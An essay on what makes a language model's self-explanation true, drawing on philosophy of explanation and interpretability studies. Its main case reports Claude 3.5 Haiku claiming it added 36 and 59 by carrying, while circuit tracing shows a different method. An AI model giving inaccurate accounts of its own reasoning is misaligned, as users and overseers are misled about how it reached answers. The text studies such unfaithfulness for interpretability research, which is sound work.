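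Whether an explanation is true depends on the explanation and the model, but its simulatability score also depends on the predictor reading it. In Mayne and colleagues' study, all five predictors worked with the same explanations. Those from Qwen 3 0.6B helped four of the predictors but not the fifth, GPT-5 mini. The explanations can't have been true for four predictors and false for one. The score therefore measures how much an explanation adds to what a particular predictor already knows and can work out.

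Hempel accepted a similar dependence for statistical explanations. A doctor can explain John Jones's quick recovery by the penicillin only until tests show that his strain resists the drug, because the penicillin then gives no reason to expect a quick recovery. As Salmon reports, Hempel concluded that such explanations are acceptable only relative to what people know at the time. This makes sense for a score, but not for the truth of a causal claim. If a hint raises the rate of B from 2 to 20 percent, it does so whether or not anyone knows it.

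The scores depend on the reader, but they aren't arbitrary. Mayne and colleagues checked whether the five predictors ranked the reference models in the same order and found an agreement of 0.75, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the size of any one score, at least for predictors like these.

### Which changes help?

A logarithmic score overcomes Scriven's objection if the explanation conveys how strong the cause is or the predictor can estimate it. It also gives credit to an explanation that expresses uncertainty. The score doesn't help if the predictor already had the right probabilities or can't understand the explanation. The G-mean corrects for how often an influence occurs, and dividing by the ceiling corrects for random answers, but neither accounts for the predictor's knowledge or skill.

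A stronger predictor might make better use of an explanation that is hard to use, but it might also predict better without one. Mayne and colleagues note both possibilities, and in their study the predictors that did best without explanations gained the least from them. We can't tell from a smaller gain alone whether the explanation was useless to the predictor or repeated information it already had. Averaging over several predictors evens out their individual quirks, but it doesn't correct for information they all have.

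Choosing different questions is a better way to control for knowledge the predictor shares with the reference model. When a language model writes the related questions, Hase and Potts keep only those on which the two models disagree about the correct answer. The predictor can't succeed on these by giving its own opinion, so it has to rely on the chain of thought. But before any training to improve the chains of thought, reading them raised the predictor's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points on a set of logic questions and on a set of questions about justice. Results on questions selected this way are also a weaker guide to how useful the explanations would be on ordinary ones.

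With these corrections, the necessity claim is only that a true explanation improves the probabilities of an observer who can use it and didn't already have them right. A score of zero counts against an explanation only if the observer meets both conditions. To check the first condition, researchers could write a small program whose rule they know and give the predictor a true explanation of it, in the same style and at the same length as the model's explanation. If the predictor doesn't improve with the true explanation either, then the zero score is no evidence that the model's explanation is false.

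## Can a false account of the mechanism predict every output?

The flagpole, barometer and paresis examples all concern which factor produced an outcome. A model's explanation can also name the right inputs but misdescribe the *mechanism*, the sequence of internal steps that turned those inputs into an answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach addition this way, but the model seems to have used a different method.

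### Two ways to reach 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation with a tool that replaces part of the model with simpler units, or *features*. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number that ends in 6. By following which features activated which others, the researchers found two paths running side by side:

- Size path: the model combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and got a sum near 92.
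- Last-digit path: it combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and got a sum ending in 5. It had memorized this result, much as people memorize the addition table.

A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and neither path carries a one.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested these paths by suppressing features inside the model. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 shut down the last-digit path, and the model answered 98. That answer alone doesn't rule out carrying, because someone who mistook the 6 for a 9 and then carried would also get 98. The better evidence against carrying is that the size path stayed mostly intact. In the school method, the tens digit depends on whether the ones add up to ten or more, so disrupting the ones should have disrupted the tens too.

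Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms, so a carrying step could exist in some part they didn't trace. The model's explanation is also partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But nothing they found corresponds to carrying the 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1.

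The model may have learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. If so, it would probably describe the method taught in school, whatever method it used.

### Why no sum gives the error away

Any sum of two two-digit numbers has the form

(10a + b) + (10c + d) = 10(a + c) + (b + d)

The school method adds b and d and carries a one if the result is ten or more. The other method only has to narrow the sum down to ten consecutive whole numbers, such as 90 to 99, because exactly one of them ends in the same digit as b + d. If its size estimate is always that close, both methods give the correct sum for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

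Someone who believes that Claude adds by carrying digits will correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. If Claude gets every sum right, the explanation has a precision of 1 on Chen and colleagues' measure. It also has an NSG of 1 for a predictor that couldn't add before reading the explanation but then follows it correctly.

When a model used education but its explanation cited occupation, 10 of the 100 related records exposed the error. Here no pair of numbers can expose a false explanation, but the model's mistakes might, because different methods go wrong in different ways. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, while a poor size estimate could also lead to 105. If the model makes no mistakes, this evidence isn't available.

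*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, like turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the mark for 5, the last digit of 15. Ameisen and colleagues regard the paths they found as essentially high- and low-precision versions of this method, so both accounts may describe much the same process.

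### What tests of faithfulness assume

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests then in use. They wanted to make the assumptions explicit and left it to later work to determine whether the assumptions are correct.

According to the *Model Assumption*, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Apart from randomness, models that reason identically do give the same answers, so an explanation that implies different answers from the model's must be wrong somewhere. Forward simulation, one of the tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, can rely on this. But identical answers don't imply identical reasoning, because a model that adds by carrying and one that uses the two paths reach the same answers in different ways.

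The false half of this assumption can also count against good explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that, under the assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of two models that make the same decisions. A tool would therefore fail if it correctly reported that one model carries and the other doesn't. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that real language models with about a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) acquire the same ability through different mechanisms. It compares them to vertebrates, insects and octopuses, which all see but use different families of proteins.

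Under the *Prediction Assumption*, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Suppose a program diagnoses heart disease in anyone who is over 60 or has chest pain. It diagnoses both a 62-year-old without pain and a 59-year-old with pain, but for different reasons. Among people without pain, it diagnoses a 61-year-old but not a 60-year-old, though it applies the same rule to both.

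The *Linearity Assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps, which color the words of an input by their importance, depend on it. The tens digit of a sum violates this assumption. Changing 36 to 30 in 36 + 51 lowers the sum from 87 to 81 and leaves the tens digit the same, but the same change in 36 + 59 lowers the sum from 95 to 89 and changes the tens digit. The effect of the 6 on the tens digit depends on the other number, so no single importance score describes it.

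### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two properties that the Model Assumption conflates. An explanation has *behavioral faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activity at each layer. Mayne and colleagues use "explanatory faithfulness" more loosely.

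The carrying account is behaviorally faithful for every sum the model gets right, but it isn't explanatorily faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the difference using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Claude's explanation correctly identifies the goal of adding the numbers but gives the wrong algorithm.

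For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct their simplified version of the model until its outputs and internal activity match the original's exactly. They warn that even an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so they also suppress features and check that the simplified version and the original respond alike.

Comparing steps is harder than comparing outputs because someone has to choose how to translate a model's internal numbers into steps such as "carry the 1". Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. They achieved a perfect match even for language models with random internal numbers, which had never learned the task. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only simple, linear translations, but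 their conclusion then depends on the assumption that models store information linearly.

### How many explanations fit?

Even with stricter rules, the evidence may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network so small that they could list the candidates. It had two inner layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only A is 1 or only B is 1. The two algorithms always agree on the output, though their intermediate results differ:

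| A | B | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only A is 1 | Only B is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network, that each reproduced every output on their own. They could interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then searched for places where the network might carry out either of two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These matches had passed a causal test called an interchange intervention, in which researchers copy an internal value from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies.

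As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one. The number of explanations fell as networks learned more tasks at once, up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

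Later studies of language models have mixed results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used riddles that require an intermediate answer. In one, the model must identify Simba to reach the final answer, Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question about Simba often changed the answer to "Simba". Across three small models, copying all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two smaller groups with no neurons in common was enough. This was much rarer when the model had been confident of its original answer.

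Such results don't always imply rival algorithms, because a model may carry out the same steps in several places. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections but seemed to perform the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of their performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

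The carrying account still fails the test, even though many other explanations may pass it. The size path survived, which should not have happened if the model was carrying.

### Explanations that make no claim about steps

Many self-explanations don't describe internal steps. If a model writes that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, this may mean only that the diagnosis depends on age. The addition example doesn't refute such a claim.

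The sufficiency claim holds for explanations about which inputs matter if the test covers every combination of inputs. An explanation that implies the right output for every combination must also be right about how the output changes when any part of the input changes. The occupation explanation in the income example would fail such a test. However, real tests cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

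Philosophers disagree about whether an account that omits the steps explains anything. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) describe *functionalists*, who accept a model as an explanation if it describes and predicts a phenomenon accurately, and *mechanists*, who also want to know its parts and how they work together. Schuster and Boge think either kind of explanation can be better, depending on its purpose.

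This defense works for "I added the two numbers" but not for "I carried the 1". The researchers had asked how the model got its answer, and it listed steps in the past tense. A charitable reader could take the list as advice on how to check the sum, and it would be good advice, but it would no longer explain what the model did.

### Is correct prediction enough?

An *instrumentalist*, who regards theories as tools for prediction, might not mind that Claude never carried the one when it added. The economist Milton Friedman defended a similar view in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he calculates the angles with complicated formulas, even though he doesn't. Similarly, we can predict Claude's sums by assuming that it carries.

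Van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, also from *The Scientific Image*, is more cautious. It holds that a theory's claims about unobservable things are true or false, but that someone can accept the theory without believing them. Accepting it requires believing only that it is right about everything observable, including events that nobody has yet observed. A perfect record on past sums therefore wouldn't be enough.

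It is also unclear whether a model's internal steps count as unobservable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can read every number inside a network exactly and change it at will, which physicists can't do with atoms. But they compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to infer features from those numbers. A constructive empiricist could therefore doubt that a "sum near 92" feature exists, but would still need a theory that correctly predicts the model's outputs when someone changes the numbers.

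Realists often reply that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this argument, which they take from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, to defend their belief in features. This argument doesn't support the carrying account, which would succeed even if it were false, because any correct method of addition will predict the answers of a model that adds correctly.

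### Outside the tested range

The methods stop agreeing once the numbers get longer. The table compares three programs that give the same answers to all two-digit sums:

| Method | 36 + 59 | 482,636 + 317,459 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 95 | 800,095 |
| Rough size and last digit | 95 | A number near 800,000 that ends in 5 |
| A memorized list of all two-digit sums | 95 | No answer |

If the size estimate is accurate to within 1 percent, about 1,600 numbers fit the description in the second row. Someone who had tested any of these programs only on two-digit sums and concluded that it carries digits would expect 800,095 from all three. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that explanations that fit the tested data equally well can make arbitrarily different predictions on new data.

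The same risk applies to explanations about which inputs matter. If a model's answers depend on age among patients between 30 and 80, we can't infer what it will do when a typing error records a patient's age as 430.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation that is useful but false by design. A system highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model at the right times, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. If the pattern broke down on a new kind of question, users couldn't tell from the highlighting.

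Knowing more about the real steps can lead to predictions that the carrying account wouldn't suggest. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*. For volume 36, which appeared in 1995, the model seemed to work out the year by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

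An instrumentalist can accept all this and ask for a broader test that includes longer numbers, the model's mistakes and changes to its internal activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports this approach, since adding questions about a system can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. A broader test makes it harder for a false account of the steps to predict correctly, though the XOR network shows that several accounts may pass even causal tests.

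Even a correct account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 doesn't tell us how it adds six-digit numbers, because it may use a different method. But a user who knows that Claude relies on a rough estimate has a reason to check longer sums, and a user who thinks it carries the one doesn't.

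## What more must a causal explanation get right?

An explanation can predict a model's answers even if it cites an effect, a mere correlate or a step that never took place, rather than a cause. Many philosophers traced similar failures of the DN model to its neglect of causation. *Causal Theories of Explanation* (2014) points out that where explanation runs in only one direction, causation often does too, and that facts irrelevant to an explanation are often causally irrelevant as well. But requiring explanations to cite causes helps little unless we can say what makes one thing a cause of another.

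### Interventions

The philosopher James Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, gives a short version of the account he set out in 2003. X causes Y if and only if:

- someone or something could change X by an intervention, and
- Y would change under at least one such intervention.

Nobody has to carry out the intervention, because the claim is about what would happen if someone did. An *intervention* changes X from outside, so that any change in Y comes through X alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that Woodward and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock place on it. Let X be whether a question contains a hint, Y the model's answer, and I a researcher's decision to add or delete the hint:

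1. I alone determines X. Nothing else affects whether the hint is there.
2. I affects Y only through X. A drug trial breaks this rule if patients recover because they expect the pill to work. A researcher breaks it by reordering the answer options while adding the hint.
3. No cause of I affects Y by a route that avoids X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting a barometer's needle breaks this rule, and so does a researcher who adds hints only to hard questions.
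4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except any that lie between X and Y. Mayne and colleagues' pairs of real records often break this rule, since two features can change at once.

These conditions use the word "cause", so they can't explain causation to someone who has no notion of it. The Encyclopedia argues that the account is still informative because none of the conditions assumes that X causes Y. A researcher can check all four and then see whether Y changes.

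Judea Pearl's notation separates observing from intervening. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when we observe that X has the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x.

To explain an outcome, on Woodward's account, one must also say how it would have differed if the cause had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of the electric field near a long, straight, evenly charged wire:

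E = λ / (2π ε₀ r)

Here λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire, and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it, so both belong in the explanation. The wire's color doesn't belong, because painting the wire doesn't change the field.

### Flagpole, barometer and paresis

If we shorten the flagpole, its shadow gets shorter. If we replace the sun with a lamp at another angle, the shadow changes again. But if we remove the shadow by blocking the sunlight, the pole stays 12 m high. So the pole's height and the angle of the light cause the shadow, not the other way around.

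The conditions on interventions also resolve Hempel's doubt about the pendulum. Changing the period by changing the length isn't an intervention on the period with respect to the length, because it acts directly on the length, which breaks condition 2. Moving the pendulum to the Moon changes the period without acting directly on the length, and the length stays the same.

Woodward thinks we can often find the direction of causation without an experiment. Over a day, the sun's angle varies independently of the pole's height, and the shadow changes while the pole doesn't. In *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, Elliott and Lange (2021) doubt that statistical patterns like this give causation its direction, but their doubt doesn't affect the experiment with the barrier.

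With air pressure as the only link between barometer and storm, the figures from the weather diary are, in Pearl's notation:

P(storm | barometer falls) = 0.67

P(storm | do(barometer falls)) = 0.24

The second figure is also the share of all days with a storm, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

Woodward's account treats paresis differently because it doesn't require a high probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough that an intervention would change the outcome or its probability. Preventing syphilis would lower a patient's chance of paresis to zero, so syphilis helps explain paresis.

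### Six conditions

The table lists the conditions a causal explanation has to meet, each with a case that motivates it and an example of a model's explanation that fails it.

| Condition | Motivating case | Failure in a model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The cited factor makes a difference to the outcome or its probability | Paresis | "I chose B because of the hint," though B is just as likely without it |
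| The direction is right | Flagpole | "I judged the risk to be high," though the model inferred the risk from its diagnosis |
| The factor still matters when other causes stay fixed | Barometer | "Because of her job," though the model used only her education |
| Nothing idle is cited | Birth control pills, hexed salt | "The payment was large and came at night," though the hour never matters |
| The dependence holds over a stated range | Stretched spring | "The essay was long," though length raises the grade only up to 1,500 words |
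| The level of detail is suitable | Smoking | "You asked how to open a brass padlock," though the metal is irrelevant |

A causal explanation is false if it cites as a cause something that is only an effect, a correlate or a factor that makes no difference. A true explanation can still mislead if it omits the conditions under which it holds or describes the cause in too much detail.

Holding other factors fixed can also uncover a cause that an ordinary change would miss. Suppose a model scores job applicants like this:

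estimated age = 22 + years of experience

score = 100 + 2 × years of experience − 2 × estimated age

Every applicant gets 56, because the two effects of experience cancel out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, experience is a *direct cause* of the score, since the score would rise with experience if someone kept the estimated age fixed, but it isn't a *total cause*. "Your experience counted in your favor" is true of the direct effect, but an applicant who read it would wrongly conclude that more experience would have raised the score.

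Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his example, the idle factor is the birth control pills that a man, John Jones, takes regularly. No man who regularly takes them gets pregnant, so we can deduce that Jones won't. In Henry Kyburg's example, a witch hexes table salt by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this sample will too. Both arguments seem to meet Hempel's conditions and predict perfectly, but Jones wouldn't get pregnant even without the pills, and the salt would dissolve even without the hex.

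A predictive test can easily miss that an explanation includes a factor the model doesn't use. Suppose a model flags payments just for being large, but someone believes it flags them for being large and made at night. That person will be wrong only about large daytime payments. If the test contains none of these, the explanation will predict every answer correctly.

The condition about range comes from generalizations such as Hooke's law for springs,

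F = −kX

where F is the force with which the spring pulls back, X the distance someone has stretched it and k its stiffness. The law fails if someone stretches the spring so far that it breaks. Hempel required laws of nature, but Woodward requires only a generalization that stays true under some range of interventions. This suits language models, for which nobody has exceptionless laws. A reader still needs to know the range, or "the essay was long" will suggest that 5,000 words would have earned an even better grade.

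On Woodward's account, a wider range makes an explanation deeper if it shows more of what the outcome depends on. By Galileo's law, a falling body's speed grows in proportion to time. Newton's theory also shows how the fall would change if the earth had a different mass or the body were much farther away. But adding Boyle's law about gases to Galileo's law doesn't deepen the explanation of the fall, even though the combination covers more systems. Chen and colleagues' generality score doesn't distinguish these two kinds of breadth. If a model explains that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly and all fish can swim," the words about fish make the test questions more varied and can raise the score, but they don't help explain why eagles can fly.

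Philosophers disagree most about how much detail a causal explanation should include. Elliott Sober argues that adding lower-level detail never makes an explanation worse, and Carl Craver regards a model that leaves out relevant parts of a mechanism as only a sketch. Smoking is a problem for this preference for detail, because any one of the cancer-causing substances in smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking accounts for most. Michael Strevens would remove every detail that made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. To explain why a window broke, for example, we can leave out whatever affected only the pattern of the cracks.

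Woodward argues that a coarser description can screen off the details of a finer one. This is his reply to critics who think his account must always favor the lowest level, because the finest description lets us answer the most questions about what would have happened. Once we know that a model refuses all requests to open someone else's padlock, we learn nothing more about the refusal from finding out that this one was brass. A user who reads that the model refused because the padlock was brass may ask again about a steel one. The explanation "because of what you asked" is too coarse, since the user can't tell from it which requests would succeed.

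### When removing the cause changes nothing

Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a well-known case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Under the *but-for test*, which courts often use, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suzy's throw fails this test, though it clearly broke the bottle.

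Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* to handle such cases, where the question is what caused one particular event. In Halpern's 2015 version, a fact or group of facts X = x caused an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables W such that, if we keep W at its actual values w, changing X would have prevented the outcome. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] leads to no outcome.
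3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions. Otherwise "she dropped a lit cigarette and sneezed" would count as the cause of a fire.

Suppose a model answers B because it copies a hint. Without the hint it would have worked out the problem and also answered B. We can write this as a small causal model, where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- copies = hint
- works it out = able and not copies
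- answers B = copies or works it out

The prompt contains the hint and the model is able to solve the problem, so both "hint" and "able" are 1.

| Situation | Copies | Works it out | Answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No hint | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No hint, "works it out" kept at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hint, but not able | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the hint alone doesn't change the answer. But when "works it out" is held at its actual value, as in the third row, the answer depends on the hint, so the hint caused the answer. The answer doesn't depend on the ability, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so the ability didn't cause the answer, just as Billy's throw didn't break the bottle.

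Backup causes are a further difficulty for the necessity claim. A model might choose B because of a hint when it could have worked out B by itself. Its explanation, "I chose B because of the hint", is true, but a reader who trusts it will expect the answer to change when researchers delete the hint, as Hase and Potts do in their test. The reader's prediction will be wrong and would also get a worse logarithmic score. The reader would predict correctly only if the explanation added that the model could have worked out B without the hint.

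Halpern requires that variables be held fixed only at their actual values, because allowing other values would count some events as causes when they aren't. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. If we may imagine that B shot and C didn't, the death depends on A having loaded the gun. The original 2001 definition counted A's act as a cause, and this example led Halpern and Pearl to revise it.

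It is less clear what counts as the cause when two factors are each sufficient and neither acts before the other. If a prompt contains two hints for B and either is enough, we have to delete both to change the answer. Halpern's 2015 definition makes the pair of hints the cause and each hint a part of it, while the earlier versions count each hint as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes Sander Beckers's alternative, in which a cause must be a necessary member of a set that is sufficient for the outcome. Each hint seems to qualify, since it is sufficient by itself. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that one definition is right, and asks only that it be useful. On any of these definitions, an explanation that mentions only one hint identifies a cause, or part of one, but is incomplete.

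John Jones's pills now look like a second sufficient cause. A person won't get pregnant if the person is male or takes the pills, just as the model answers B if it sees either hint. The difference lies in the mechanism. The pills have no pregnancy to prevent in a man, so we should add a variable:

pills prevent pregnancy = takes pills and not male

For Jones its value is 0. If we keep it at 0 and imagine that Jones is female, pregnancy is no longer ruled out, so his being male is the cause and the pills are not part of it. Halpern uses the same device to show that lightning can be the only cause of a forest fire even though someone has also dropped a match.

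The same distinction applies to two programs that give identical answers:

- Program 1 checks for both hints and answers B if it finds at least one.
- Program 2 checks for the first hint, answers B if it finds it, and looks for the second only if it doesn't.

When both hints are present, "because of the second hint" is partly right about Program 1 and false about Program 2. We can't tell the programs apart by changing the prompt. Testing every combination of inputs would show how the answers depend on the hints in general, but not which hint produced a particular answer. Halpern and Pearl (2008) accept in *Causes and Explanations* that their verdicts are relative to the chosen causal model, and think people should argue about which model describes the situation better. For these programs, the steps the computer ran would settle that argument.

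*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies Halpern's definition to the predictions of neural networks, which include language models. Redundancy is common in such networks, so *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that a component may play a role even if disabling it doesn't change the model's behavior.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, raises the related problem that each step in a chain of causes can depend on the one before without the last step depending on the first. In one example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder, so the boulder didn't save the hiker. A model's written reasoning can have the same structure. The model may identify a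 trick in a question, correct for it and answer 12. If it would have answered 12 without the trick, the trick doesn't explain the answer.

A step can belong in an explanation even if it doesn't affect the final answer. Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list from 3 to 4. Earlier researchers had found an internal feature that promotes the next number, but their method kept only features that changed the output, so it didn't show what activates this one. Mueller looked for what does and found a chain from particular numbers to sequences of numbers to increasing sequences. These earlier steps help explain how the model recognizes a list, even where they make no measurable difference to the output.

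### Rival accounts

After Salmon gave up defining explanation by statistics, he proposed in 1984 that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies, while a change to the edge of a moving shadow disappears unless someone keeps remaking it. This account handles Suzy and Billy easily, because Suzy's rock struck the bottle and Billy's didn't.

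Salmon's theory drops the requirement that the cited factor make a difference and requires a continuous physical connection instead. Hitchcock objected that a cue stick gives a billiard ball both momentum and a chalk mark. The ball carries both into a collision, but only the momentum helps explain where the balls go next. In 1997 Salmon conceded the point and suggested requiring statistical relevance as well. The objection is even more serious for language models, because almost every word of the prompt feeds into the computation, so tracing processes would pick out nearly all of them.

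The two accounts also disagree about omissions. If a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, Woodward's account counts the omission as a cause, since watering would have saved the plant. Salmon's doesn't, because no process connects the forgetting to the plant. A model's explanation can also cite an omission, as in "I used miles because you didn't ask for kilometers." Most users would accept this as an explanation if asking for kilometers would have changed the units.

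Kitcher held that we should start from unification, the idea that the best explanations derive many conclusions from few patterns of argument, and that causal claims follow from it. He would therefore drop interventions from the definition, but he hoped unification would still give explanations the right direction and rule out idle factors. For example, "Men don't get pregnant" covers Jones and every other man, so a separate pattern for men on the pill adds nothing. Barnes's system of particles casts doubt on whether unification gives the right direction.

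Claude's addition suggests another difficulty. The explanation "It carries the 1" fits the model's sums into a pattern that already covers schoolchildren's, while the two-path account needs a new pattern. If we consider only two-digit sums, the false account unifies more. Kitcher could reply that we should also count the results of suppressing features inside the model, which the carrying account can't derive. This is a good reply, but it makes unification depend on evidence from interventions.

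Other philosophers argue that some explanations aren't causal at all. Marc Lange's example is a mother who can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 isn't divisible by three. Another is Leonhard Euler's proof that no one could walk across each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once because of how they connected the parts of the city. Defenders of such explanations would drop the requirement of a causal link but could keep the conditions on direction and idle factors. Woodward accepts that these explanations exist. Someone could build another bridge in Königsberg, but the link between the layout and the possible walks is mathematical. Strevens thinks the mathematics only represents facts about causes.

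We can explain a few facts about language models this way. If a model answers three yes/no questions, at least two of its answers must match, whatever happens inside it. But when a model writes "I said no because 23 isn't divisible by three", the arithmetic explains why 23 things can't be split evenly three ways. The model could have guessed, so whether the arithmetic led to its answer is still a causal question.

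### What remains of prediction

Woodward's account requires a causal explanation to predict more than the outcomes for new inputs. He describes causal reasoning from ordinary data as an attempt to predict how experiments would turn out without performing them. The explanation must let us derive the outcome, or at least its probability, from a generalization and the facts of the case. It must also give the right result when someone changes those facts from outside, including the combinations of changes that reveal backup causes.

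Suppose a model reads a patient's symptoms, forms a risk rating and outputs an urgency score. Two accounts agree that the risk rating is twice the number of symptoms but disagree about the score:

- Account 1: urgency = symptoms + 3 × risk
- Account 2: urgency = 7 × symptoms

For a patient with one symptom, both accounts predict a risk rating of 2 and an urgency of 7. They also agree about every other patient, since 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 and both scores grow in proportion to the number of symptoms. But if someone raises the risk rating inside the model by 1 without changing the symptoms, the urgency should rise by 3 on Account 1 and stay the same on Account 2. The explanation "I rated this case urgent because I judged the risk to be high" can be true only if changing the risk rating in this way changes the urgency.

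## How can a causal claim about a model be tested by experiment?

If an explanation names a real cause, changing that cause and nothing else should usually change the model's behavior. Researchers can make such changes in the prompt or inside the model. Changing the prompt is easier, since anyone can edit the text and run the model again, but researchers still have to work out which of the prompt's many features are worth editing.

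### Editing the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues automated this work with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system in which language models run the experiments. It has four steps:

1. Sample: The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Screen: A second model, the investigator, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether a response shows the behavior, and this question then stays fixed.
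3. Investigate: The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs. It tries about 10 to 15 edits, some of them aimed at rival explanations.
4. Verify: A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers drop cases with low scores.

An investigation costs about $1.90. One of them concerned the earlier example of randomNum(max, min), a function that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Besides renaming both parameters to "a" and "b", the investigator tried several other edits:

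| Edit | Responses with the error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| Rename both, to "a" and "b" | 3 |
| Rename only "max" | 17 |
| Rename only "min" | 7 |
| Rename both, to "upper" and "lower" | 57 |
| Remove the rest of the program | 93 |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73 |

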